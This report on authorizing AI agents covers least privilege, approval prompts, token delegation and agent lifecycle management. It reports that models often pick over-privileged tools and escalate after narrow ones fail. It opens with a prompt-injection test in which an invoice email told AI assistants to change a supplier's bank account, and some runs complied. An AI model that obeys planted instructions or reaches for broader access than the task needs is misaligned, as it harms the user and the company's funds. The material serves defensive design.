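Limiting what the agent reads can also help. Alhindi built a team of agents that processed invoices and sent it an email from a supplier's usual address, with a note instructing any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The team changed the account in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the mail with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, no agent received the note and no account changed. Ana's company could do the same for invoices, but not for mail that her agent has to summarize.

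### Whether models choose narrow permissions

In simulated tests, several models often used a more powerful tool than the task required. If models reliably chose the least powerful tool, companies could skip many of these controls. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could complete the task, three of which had broader powers than necessary. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal HR form or by writing directly to the database. Six models used a broad tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

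Models turned to broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. Yang and colleagues had each narrow tool fail once with a temporary fault, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of overly broad tools. One such method made a Qwen model much less likely to carry out harmful tasks, but the model's use of overly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

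Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, because the models hadn't been told how powerful the tools were. This reduced premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, the label mainly delayed the switch to broad tools until each narrow tool had failed once. Combining the label with an instruction to use minimal permissions worked better, but even in the best case, the share of tasks completed without any broad tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%. They recommend labels as a low-overhead addition to enforcement.

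Models also make mistakes when they write the permission list themselves. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which leading models left out access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't need. This is a reason to have a person review the policies that Progent's model drafts, at least for payments.

### Whether users choose them

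Many agent programs let a user approve an action with either "Allow once" or "Always allow". The second usually approves every later use of the same tool. If Ana chooses it to let her agent email a brochure to a customer, the agent can later email any file to anyone.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a third option with 16 people. Its system, ConLeash, offered lasting permissions with a boundary, such as reading files in one project folder, and asked again when the agent tried to cross it. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when lasting permissions covered the whole tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. People seem willing to accept narrow permissions if the program works out the boundary and interrupts them less.

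Li and colleagues recruited their small sample through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. They also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and a blanket "Always allow" caught none. The comparison favors ConLeash because Li and colleagues defined the boundaries the same way their system does, but blanket permissions inherently catch no such actions.

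### How approval works

In the systems above, a request needs approval when it falls outside existing limits: a policy expansion in Progent, an unexpected call in PAuth or a crossed boundary in ConLeash. A company can also require approval every time for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier. An authorization server can also determine independently that a request needs the user's confirmation.

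The user then needs enough information to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends showing her a plain description of the action and how easily she could undo it, with buttons to approve, reject or modify it. She should be able to view the agent's reasons, and the agent should wait if she doesn't answer. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line. For a payment, Ana needs at least the payee, the amount and the account, and a warning if the account differs from the one the company paid last time.

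Her answer also has to reach the payment service in a form the service can check. Kasselman and colleagues hold that a click in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorization. The service receives only the agent's request, and a faulty or compromised agent could report a click that Ana never made. An agent that controls her computer might even click the button itself. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require every such confirmation to be tied to a grant from the authorization server.

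They suggest using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed for requests that start on one device and get approval on another. For Ana's bill, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies Ana and describes the payment, for example with `authorization_details`.
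2. The server sends a notification to an app on her phone.
3. She authenticates on the phone, reads the description and approves or denies the payment.
4. If she approves, the server issues the agent an access token for that payment.
5. The payment service checks the token before it pays.

The agent may influence what Ana reads, even though it controls neither the phone nor the token. CIBA lets the client supply a short message for the screen, and ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose. A compromised agent could write "electricity bill" in that message and request something else. The server should therefore build the description from the same details it will put in the token.

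CIBA also assumes that the client starts the process, so Kasselman and colleagues consider it a poor fit for approvals needed partway through a task.

The draft *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) adds a record of the approval. In its example, a user asks for "something cheap" on the night of 11 November. The agent turns this into a rule that allows purchases up to $50 and sends it to the authorization server. The server shows the user a sentence about adding items under $50 to her cart before 23:59. If she agrees, the server issues a token that refers to the rule and contains a signed record of the displayed text, her action and the time. The shop checks the token and applies the rule. In a later dispute, the record would show that she accepted $50 as the meaning of "cheap". It wouldn't show that the sentence matched the rule, so the server has to translate the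 rule accurately. This version of the draft expired in September 2026.

### Approval fatigue

All of this depends on people reading what they approve, and many don't. Li and colleagues asked their 16 participants about their habits before the experiment. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to dismiss them. These are self-reports from a small group. During the experiment, participants chose a blanket "Always allow" in only 13.3% of decisions, perhaps because they knew researchers were recording them.

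*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the action had been approved automatically, often because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The reports don't show how often people approve without reading when nothing goes wrong.

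The objection is therefore that an approval prompt may give a company a record of consent without much actual consent. This objection is strong, and sending every request to Ana's phone would make it stronger. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often to have a second language model review actions, and users may have little or no control over that model. Such reviewers also make mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports that Anthropic's approval classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far.

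The user can also approve a plan instead of each step. Ana could review a list of eight invoices, with payees, accounts and amounts, and approve the whole list. The agent can then pay those eight without asking again, and the payment service can reject a ninth. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* names Devin, a coding agent, as a product that works with approved plans. Plan approval works well when the steps are known in advance. If the agent has to read an email to find out what to do next, either the plan is vague or the agent has to ask for another approval.

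Another response is to prompt the user only for rare actions with serious consequences and let a program handle the rest. The Progent results suggest this is feasible, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls in the user study without asking, because they fell within a boundary the participant had already set. Prompts that adapt to the risk of each action could reduce interruptions while maintaining good security, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no product that used them as of May 2026.

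Ana can combine the two replies. Her agent could read mail and draft answers without asking, pay the invoices on Monday's list, and send a request to her phone only when a supplier is new or its bank details have changed. She would see a few prompts a month, each about something she has reason to check. A fixed rule that compares account numbers should trigger those prompts, because a model that has just read a fraudulent email is unreliable at deciding whether to ask her.

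## Passing access on to other agents and tools

Ana's approvals cover what her own agent does, but her agent may not do all the work itself. Suppose she asks it to arrange a workshop with a supplier. Her agent asks another team's events agent to book the venue. The events agent calls a booking tool, which asks the company's payment service to pay the deposit. The payment service now has to decide whether a tool Ana has never heard of may spend money on her behalf.

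### Why forwarding the token is dangerous

In the simplest arrangement, Ana's agent sends its access token to the events agent, which forwards it to the booking tool, which forwards it to the payment service. Until the token expires, each program can use every right it grants, including rights unrelated to venues. The log attributes the payment to Ana's agent because the token doesn't identify the other two programs. Forwarding also requires the payment service to accept tokens issued for other services, so a token stolen from another tool might work there too.

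Each handoff leaves another copy of the token that could leak. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a forwarded token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. The risk grows with the token's lifetime. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that some companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents, and recommends lifetimes of minutes for most tasks.

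A company can use DPoP, a method Otsuka and colleagues describe, to tie a token to the agent's private key so that a copy is useless without the key. The events agent doesn't have that key, so it needs its own token.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The version of the protocol released on 28 July 2026 forbids tool servers from forwarding the tokens they receive. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a tool server must reject any token that wasn't issued specifically for it. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. Agents must also specify which server they want a token for, although this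 has an effect only if the authorization server supports it.

Some software breaks the rule. A bug report on GitLab, *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, describes a server that turns ordinary web services into tools and passes the agent's token on to them. The report warns that complying would cause other problems. For instance, a general-purpose server like this might have to register with every service it connects to and keep a separate token for each user.

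Those stored tokens would be worth stealing. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a tool server gets the combined permissions of all its tools. They also criticize the protocol for letting an agent that has signed in to a server use every tool there without a separate check for each one. Ana's company would do better to run its payment and calendar tools on different servers.

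A tool server can also become a confused deputy if it uses one fixed client ID at an outside service. Suppose Ana has already approved the server there, and the service has stored her approval. An attacker registers a program with the tool server and sends Ana a link that starts a new connection. Because the connection uses the client ID she approved, the outside service may skip the consent screen. If it does, the attacker's program gets access to her account. The protocol therefore requires the tool server to get Ana's consent for each newly registered program before sending her to the outside service.

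### A narrower token at each step

Instead of forwarding a token, each program can exchange the one it received for a new one, using the same token exchange that converts a chat app's token into one for the payment service. The company's authorization server can narrow the scopes each time and add the new program to the `act` claim. The payment service might then receive a token with these claims:

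```json
{
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "deposits.pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/tools/booking",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/events",
      "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/ana-finance" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the program making the request, here the booking tool. The events agent and Ana's agent are nested inside it. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, a service may base its decision on the user and the current actor, but earlier actors are listed only for information. The payment service therefore won't apply the company's limits on Ana's agent just because the agent appears in the token, so the authorization server has to apply them during the exchanges.

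The nested record also doesn't show which rights each program had. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim that adds this. Each entry lists who delegated to whom, when, with which scopes, and which server issued or validated the step. The receiving service runs seven checks, including whether each recipient is the next delegator and whether any step adds scopes. This is one developer's proposal, and it doesn't require a separate signature for each step. Without those signatures, the service has to trust whoever signed the whole token to have recorded the earlier steps correctly.

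### The attenuation rule

Attenuation means passing on no more rights than one holds, and usually fewer. Number the programs in order, so that Ana's agent is 1, the events agent is 2 and the booking tool is 3. Let E(n) be everything that program n can do for Ana at a given moment. The rule is:

E(n+1) ⊆ E(n)

If every step obeys it, the last program stays within Ana's rights, U:

1. E(1) = U ∩ G ∩ P, so E(1) ⊆ U.
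2. E(n) ⊆ E(n−1) ⊆ … ⊆ E(1) ⊆ U.

The proof applies to a single moment, so the payment service has to check Ana's current rights, as it would for her own agent. She may have lost her right to make payments while the booking tool still holds a token.

E(n) also has to include any of a program's own rights that it uses for Ana. Suppose the events agent can open every venue contract in the company and uses that permission to answer a question from Ana's agent. Ana may learn the terms of a contract she isn't allowed to read, even though every token in the chain was narrower than the last.

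### Two helpers, one budget

Suppose Ana lets her agent spend €500 on the whole workshop. Her agent gives the events agent a token for up to €500 and a catering agent another for the same amount. Neither helper can make a payment that Ana's agent couldn't have made, so both steps obey the attenuation rule. But together they can spend €1,000, and ten helpers with such tokens could spend €5,000. The rule limits which actions each program may take without accounting for money that other programs have already spent.

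Ana's agent could divide the allowance, giving €300 to the events agent and €200 to the catering agent and keeping nothing for itself. Together the two agents can't spend more than €500, and neither has to track the other's spending. However, one agent can run short while the other has money left. If the room costs €320 and lunch costs €150, the total is €470, but the events agent can't pay for the room until someone moves €20 to it.

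Alternatively, both tokens can refer to one budget, and the payment service can subtract every payment from it. After the €320 room, €180 remains, which is enough for lunch. The service has to check the balance and subtract the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two payments of €300 that arrive together could both pass the check before the service records either, and the agents would spend €600.

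A shared counter is the better choice for Ana's company because all its payments already go through one service. If the helpers buy from unrelated shops that each check their own tokens, no single service tracks the total, and dividing the allowance is safer.

### A token for one operation

The payment service may itself consist of several programs, such as one that receives requests, one that looks for fraud and one that moves the money. If they pass the access token among themselves, it can leak there too. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, have the program at the entrance exchange the access token for one that covers a single operation. For the workshop deposit, it might contain:

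```json
{
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "txn": "7c1e-deposit-0412",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "scope": "pay-deposit",
  "req_wl": "payment-gateway",
  "tctx": { "amount": "300.00", "currency": "EUR", "payee": "Harbor Rooms" },
  "iat": 1778594400,
  "exp": 1778594700
}
```

`tctx` holds the details of the operation, which stay the same as the token moves from program to program. If an attacker takes over the fraud checker and changes the request to €3,000, the program that moves the money can detect the change because the token allows only €300. The issuing server must not grant more scope than the original access token had, and it must refuse to issue a token if it can't determine that scope.

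This token expires after five minutes, but a thief could reuse it within that time. The payment service can prevent this by storing each `txn` value and rejecting repeats, although that is difficult if many copies of the service run without shared memory. The token may also outlast the access token it replaced. If the access token expires at 14:01, the deposit could still go through at 14:04.

The standard fields identify Ana and the program that requested the token, but not her agent. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an April draft, adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for whoever started its work. The main draft is further along, and by late August 2026 the OAuth working group had reached consensus on it and planned to submit it in December to the body that approves IETF standards.

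### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, every handoff requires a request to a central server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The issuer signs an identifier with a secret key, k. Whoever holds the token can then add a restriction, called a caveat, and calculate a new signature using the previous signature as the key:

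s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a text into a short code, from which nobody can practically recover the key. Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to Ana's agent, and the booking tool eventually receives this version:

```text
identifier   payments for Ana, workshop
caveat 1     amount <= 500               added by the payment service
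caveat 2     payee == "Harbor Rooms"     added by Ana's agent
caveat 3     amount <= 300               added by Ana's agent
caveat 4     time < 2026-05-12 18:00     added by the events agent
```

The tool receives the caveats and the last signature, s₄. It can't remove the time limit without s₃, which it can't calculate from s₄. The payment service knows k, so it can recalculate every signature. It pays only if the final signature matches and the request meets every caveat. Adding a caveat can only rule out requests, so the token itself enforces attenuation.

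One weakness of macaroons is that every service that checks them needs the secret key, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. Biscuit, a newer format that began at the French hosting company Clever Cloud, uses public-key signatures instead. Services can check a Biscuit token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to issue tokens. Neither format solves the budget problem, because Ana's agent can give copies of the same token to two helpers.

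| | Exchange at a central server | Macaroons and Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One request to the server per handoff, and handoffs stop if the server is down | The holder narrows the token immediately, even offline |
| Privacy | The server learns about every handoff | The issuer doesn't learn about a handoff when it happens, but recipients can usually read the earlier restrictions |
| Revocation | The server can refuse further exchanges, though existing tokens may work until they expire | Holders can keep passing the token on, so services need a list of cancelled tokens or short expiry times |

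For payments, central exchange is usually worth the delay because the company can stop further handoffs and has a record of who was involved. The "added by" notes in the example are only for the reader, and an ordinary macaroon doesn't prove who added a caveat. Local narrowing is more attractive when an agent starts dozens of helpers for a few seconds each, for example to search different folders. But large mail and calendar providers generally expect OAuth tokens, so a company would need its own gateway to use macaroons with them.

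### Access to another company's service

The booking tool may belong to an outside provider with its own authorization server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an agent can get access to such a tool based on the user's sign-in at work. The agent's app and the outside provider must both already accept sign-ins from the company's identity provider, the system that handles its employees' accounts.

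1. Ana signs in to the agent's app through the identity provider, and the app receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The app sends this statement to the identity provider and requests a grant for the booking provider. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a grant that identifies Ana and the app and can list the scopes.
3. The app presents the grant to the booking provider's authorization server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token.
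4. The app uses that token to call the booking service.

Ana doesn't see a consent screen at the booking provider, so her employer decides for her, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as an administrator approving permissions for everyone. The employer also gains oversight of connections between apps, which ordinary OAuth doesn't report to the identity provider. The booking provider can still narrow or refuse the request, and the grant can include structured details such as a €300 limit.

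The draft is less helpful for identifying agents because it makes the `act` claim optional and leaves future extensions to define how the identity provider should check an actor's token. If one app hosts twenty agents, the booking provider may learn which app is calling but not which agent.

The draft was still with the working group in October 2026, and version 04 was due to expire on 22 November. Companies have already started building parts of the system, and Parecki (2026) mentioned feedback from several of them in a May message to the working group.

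### Whether anyone can verify a chain across companies today

The supplier that Ana is inviting has its own identity provider, so this grant doesn't help its agents recognize hers. Otsuka and colleagues believe that no deployed protocol can prove, by the third or fourth handoff, which person authorized which agent to do what. They add that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. For example, software can't tell whether one company's `booking.confirm` scope is narrower than another's `deposits.pay`. Many companies may struggle even with their own agents. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

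The OpenID Foundation group agrees that current token formats are inadequate. In its example of a request that passes through several agents, the last service may be able to identify only "Agent D" as the requester. But it attributes many of the risks to how companies decide whom to trust, for example by using lists of approved partners kept by hand. It suggests OpenID Federation, in which organizations publish signed information about themselves and recognized authorities vouch for them.

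Kasselman and colleagues are more confident in existing work and recommend a general IETF draft for carrying identity and authorization between domains. The sign-in grant builds on that draft, which still requires the receiving authorization server to trust the one that issued the grant. Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal has the same requirement, since one of the seven checks is that the service trusts every issuer in the chain. A booking provider that doesn't know Ana's company can't pass that check, whatever the token format.

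Otsuka and colleagues are right that services generally can't verify delegation chains that pass through several unrelated companies today. One company can keep a reliable chain within its own systems, and two companies can verify a handoff if they trust the same identity provider. Otsuka and colleagues also argue that more engineering alone won't solve the problem. This is true in that companies also have to agree on whom to trust, but they have done so before. Web browsers can check the certificate of a site they have never visited because browser makers and websites rely on shared certificate authorities. Comparing scopes is harder, but structured details would help because software can check that €300 is less than €500 whatever each company calls the permission.

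Agents can pass along many requests without proof of the user's authorization. Suppose Ana's agent asks a supplier's agent why a delivery is late, and the supplier's agent asks the courier. The supplier's agent can use the supplier's own account, just as an employee would on the phone. The courier doesn't need Ana's name or proof that she authorized the question. Another company needs proof of her authorization only when a service there will use her account, disclose her data or spend money on her behalf.

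## Keeping the agent's access in step with its user

Any service that acts on Ana's authority relies on records of what she may do and which agent acts for her. Those records go out of date. For example, Ana was paying invoices when her company set up her agent in March, but she no longer did so by June. Someone has to keep the agent's access current, starting on the day the company registers the agent.

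### The inventory and the sponsor

A company can only update the agents it knows about, so it needs an inventory of every agent and who is responsible for it. Administrators can look up an agent's status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs in Entra, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Entra also had a separate agent registry, which Microsoft began retiring on 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) describes Agent 365 as the single catalog that replaces it.

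An agent that Ana installs on her laptop and runs under her own account won't appear in the inventory unless somebody adds it. Microsoft's own products left gaps too, because some agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, had no Agent ID. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page on the change-tracking site Entradiff, reports that Microsoft began migrating them automatically in September. It also describes a setting that lets any user in an organization create a blueprint, so an inventory can grow faster than anyone can check it.

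Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each new agent identity or blueprint. An employee who creates an agent through an app without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor. A program that creates agents with no user present must name a sponsor.

The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and what access it should keep. After a suspicious action, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent was behaving as expected. The owner, a technical role that Microsoft makes optional, manages credentials and settings. A group can be a sponsor, and every member then has the same powers. The agent still has a sponsor if one member leaves, but each member may assume another is watching it.

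According to Microsoft, a sponsor can disable or delete the agent and change its sponsors, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on. This division is sensible because a sponsor who notices a problem can stop the agent immediately, and someone else has to agree before it restarts. In Compass Security's June tests, however, sponsors could only add more sponsors, so a company should check that its sponsors can disable an agent before they need to.

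Disabling the agent is also safer than blocking it with Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, rules aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. Blocking Ana's agent this way would not have stopped it from reading her mail.

### Access that ends unless someone renews it

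Entra can give an agent an access package, a bundle of group memberships, permissions and administrative roles with an end date. The agent or its sponsor can request one, or an administrator can assign one. According to Microsoft, Entra notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches. The sponsor can then ask for an extension if company policy allows it, and the request may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access on the end date.

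Access should end unless the sponsor extends it, because a sponsor who has forgotten about an agent won't remember to withdraw its rights. But a useful agent may then stop working while its sponsor is on holiday. A sponsor who receives forty expiry notices may also extend every agent's access without reading them, as tired users do with approval prompts.

A periodic review covers more than one package because the reviewer decides whether the agent should exist at all. At an online event on 12 May, Microsoft (2026) said that companies could require such reviews but still had to handle them manually. It has since released lifecycle policies in preview. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that these policies can require regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with a grace period before Entra takes action. In its guidance, Microsoft adds that a policy should specify what happens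 when an owner leaves, what triggers a review and when to block an agent, and warns that without enforcement the policy is only a document.

A separate preview policy, which administrators have to turn on, covers unused agents. It notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it 365 days later.

Inactivity is a weak test for an agent like Ana's. The agent sorts her mail at three every morning, so it never looks inactive, even if she stopped reading the results in April. An attacker who takes over a forgotten agent also keeps it active. Reconfirmation can catch both cases if the sponsor looks at what the agent has been doing. A list of permissions it hasn't used since the last review would help her more than a button marked "still needed".

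### When the user changes jobs

When Ana moved to planning on 1 June, her grant still included permission to make payments, so her agent could start paying invoices again if she covered for a colleague in August. A review on the day she moved could have removed that permission, and she would then have had to knowingly approve it again in August.

Entra doesn't necessarily prompt that review. Microsoft offers workflow templates that notify managers and cosponsors when a sponsor changes roles or leaves. Ana's move triggers a notice if she sponsors her own agent, but not if Ben sponsors it, even though her rights have changed. The company could start a review whenever a user of an agent changes jobs, but it would first need a list of each agent's users. The details that Microsoft displays for an agent include its sponsors but not the people it acts for, so an administrator would have to identify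 those people from the logs.

### When the sponsor leaves

If Ana sponsors her own agent and leaves the company, Microsoft automatically transfers the sponsorship to her manager so that a person is still responsible for the agent. Other workflow tasks can warn the manager and any cosponsors beforehand, which gives Ana a chance to explain what the agent does.

Erik is now responsible for the agent, but he has not become its user. The user's rights limit what the agent can do. A sponsor decides whether to keep the agent, and may have no right to open the user's mail. If Ben had sponsored Ana's agent and then left, it should have kept the same access under a new sponsor.

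In Microsoft's token exchange, the agent needs a token from Ana's sign-in to act for her. Making Erik the sponsor doesn't give the agent a token to act for him. Once the company disables Ana's account, she has no rights, so the agent has none to use on her behalf.

A developer could easily get this wrong by storing a single "responsible person" for each agent and using that person's rights. When Erik replaces Ana as that person, the agent can again pay invoices up to the €500 limit in her old grant, because Erik can pay up to €50,000. Ana's broad scope for reading files now also lets the agent open the payroll file, which Erik can access. Her scope for reading mail now lets it read Erik's mailbox, and it may still be following Ana's instructions about what to do with the messages.

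Managers usually have more rights than the people who report to them, so this mistake tends to widen the agent's access with every departure. If Erik leaves too, the agent moves to the finance director. Testing whether the agent stays within its user's rights would not catch the mistake, because the agent does stay within Erik's rights. The agent has no valid grant to use those rights, because Ana could delegate only her own access and Erik has not delegated any of his.

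Erik should disable the agent until he has decided whether anyone needs it. If Ana's successor wants to use it, she should grant it access herself, and the company should delete the notes it kept from Ana's mail. Erik also has to check for rights the agent holds in its own name, such as group memberships from an access package. Those never depended on Ana, so they continue after she leaves. Entra now sends Erik the requests to renew them, although he may know less about them than anyone else.

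### Sending agent records to other services

Many outside services keep their own accounts for a company's employees. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard way for the company's directory to create, update and remove those accounts. When Ana moves to planning, the directory can use SCIM to notify an outside expense service that she has left the payments group.

The IETF has not yet extended SCIM to agents, though several people have drafted ways to do it. *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (IETF, 2026) describes work in March to merge two competing proposals. One of them, *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), expired in April. In June, Wahl, Zollner and two colleagues, who work for Microsoft, Okta and Nextident, published a new draft, *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management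 (SCIM)* (2026). No working group had adopted it by August, and it was due to expire on 7 December.

The draft requires an agent's record to contain a display name, a unique username and a field that marks the agent as active or inactive. The record can also list responsible parties, which the draft calls owners. It has no field for an end date or for the user the agent acts for. The draft also lets an agent join groups the way an employee does, which makes it easy to copy Ana's group memberships to her agent by mistake.

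*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes an optional addition to an agent's record that includes start and end dates. After the end date, a service should treat the agent as suspended and issue it no new tokens, even if its record is still marked "active". A reviewer can also search for agents whose end date has passed but whose record nobody has updated.

The addition keeps the simple active field but sets it according to a more detailed status with five states. An agent starts as "established", which means it can't yet sign in, and then becomes "active". An administrator can suspend it and later reinstate it. The "quarantined" state is for security investigations, so the service must block all access, cancel the agent's tokens and leave the record unchanged as evidence. The last state, "archived", is permanent.

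Kushwaha deliberately leaves out the link between agent and user, arguing that tokens already express delegation. A SCIM message to the expense service about Ana's new job would therefore include no information about her agent. This is harmless if the service checks Ana's record whenever the agent makes a request, because a single update then limits both Ana and the agent.

### How long the agent can keep a lost right

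Some services don't look up the user's rights. They rely on what the authorization server wrote in the token, such as a list of Ana's groups, until the token expires. If L is the token's lifetime and a is its age when Ana loses a right, the agent keeps that right for a further

D = L − a

The delay is longest when the server issued the token just before the change, because a is then close to zero. If changes happen at random moments, the average delay is half the lifetime. With a 60-minute token and an agent that makes two calls a second, the most it can do with the lost right is

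60 minutes × 60 seconds × 2 calls = 7,200 calls

and the average is 3,600. If every call fetches one message, an agent could copy a large mailbox in that time. Few agents keep up this pace for an hour in ordinary use, but one that an attacker controls might.

The limit holds only if the server leaves the right Ana lost out of the next token. If the server checks only whether her account is active, it will include the old right in the new token, and the agent can keep that right indefinitely.

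The calculation also starts only when the company removes the right from its records. If the personnel department enters Ana's move three days late, she and her agent can both pay invoices for three more days. The rule holds because the agent never exceeds Ana's rights, but she has rights she shouldn't have, and no token setting can correct that.

### Ways to shorten the delay

The table compares four arrangements for a company with 1,000 agents that each make two calls a second. It assumes that the authorization server uses up-to-date rights and that an event signal takes five seconds to arrive.

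| Arrangement | Longest delay | One agent's calls in that time | Requests to the authorization server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 7,200 | About 0.3 a second |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 600 | About 3 a second |
| Check on every call | Almost none | At most one or two | About 2,000 a second |
| 60-minute tokens with event signals | 5 seconds, or 60 minutes if a signal is lost | 10, or 7,200 | About 0.3 a second, plus renewals after a signal |

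Shortening token lifetimes is the easiest change because the services don't have to do anything new. Three renewals a second is a light load for the authorization server, but if that server is down for more than five minutes, every agent stops working.

Checking with the server on every call nearly removes the delay but makes the company far more dependent on that server. Each call has to wait for an answer, and none can go ahead while the server is down. A service can reuse each answer for 30 seconds to reduce the load, but this brings back a delay of up to 30 seconds, or 60 calls.

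With event signals, the system that learns of a change notifies the services. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a common way to send such notices. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about changes that affect access already in use. Kasselman and colleagues let any service or agent subscribe to these notices. A notice might report that someone has ended a session or disabled an account. The recipient should cut back access, for instance by discarding stored tokens or requesting a new one with updated limits. Kasselman and colleagues require the recipient to act "without undue delay" but don't set a specific time limit.

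Kushwaha considers SCIM too slow for urgent changes because services typically poll for updates at intervals. He recommends sending a signal when an agent enters or leaves quarantine, or when a company archives it. He doesn't recommend one for an ordinary suspension, so a service that relies on signals might miss it.

Ana's job change is harder to signal well than a departure because she keeps her account and loses only one right. A notice that her session has ended would also interrupt the agent's work on her mail and calendar. The services should instead discard the old token and let the agent fetch a new one that doesn't cover payments.

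The main drawback of signals is the setup work, because each service needs software to receive them and an agreement with whoever sends them. A service that doesn't subscribe, or that misses a message, keeps accepting the token until it expires, so signals are a poor reason to keep long-lived tokens.

Ana's company can use different methods for different tasks. Five-minute tokens would suit mail and calendar work, along with signals sent when an account is disabled. For payments, the company should check access every time. An analyst's agent pays perhaps a few dozen invoices a month, so the extra requests add almost no overhead.

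### What the log has to record

With any delay, some calls may succeed after the user has lost the right to make them. To find those calls later, an investigator needs the time of every call and of every change in rights. The table applies the minimum log entry from Kasselman and colleagues to the electricity bill that Ana's agent failed to pay on 1 June.

| What the log records | Example | What an investigator can't establish without it |
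|---|---|---|
| Agent | `spiffe://company.example/agents/ana-finance` | Which agent to stop |
| User | `ana@company.example` | Whose rights the service should have applied |
| Resource and action | Payment service, pay €180 | What the agent tried to do |
| Decision | Refused | Whether any money moved |
| Time | 1 June, 13:20 UTC | Whether Ana still had the right |
| Request number | `b41f-2207` | Which entries in other systems belong to the same task |
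| Condition of the agent | Software check passed | Whether the service already had reason to distrust it |
| Revocation and its cause, if any | None | Why access later stopped |

An investigator can use the request number to follow a payment from the agent through a booking tool to the bank, but only if each system passes the number on. Services should also log an identifier or a hash of the token instead of the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could copy the token and use it.

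The list doesn't include the sponsor, so a company should keep a separate, dated history of sponsors. Someone who investigates the June payment in October will find Erik listed as the sponsor in the directory, although Ana was responsible for the agent in June.

Some platforms don't provide the information needed for the first row. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when a developer publishes it. The same problem occurs wherever agents share an API key.

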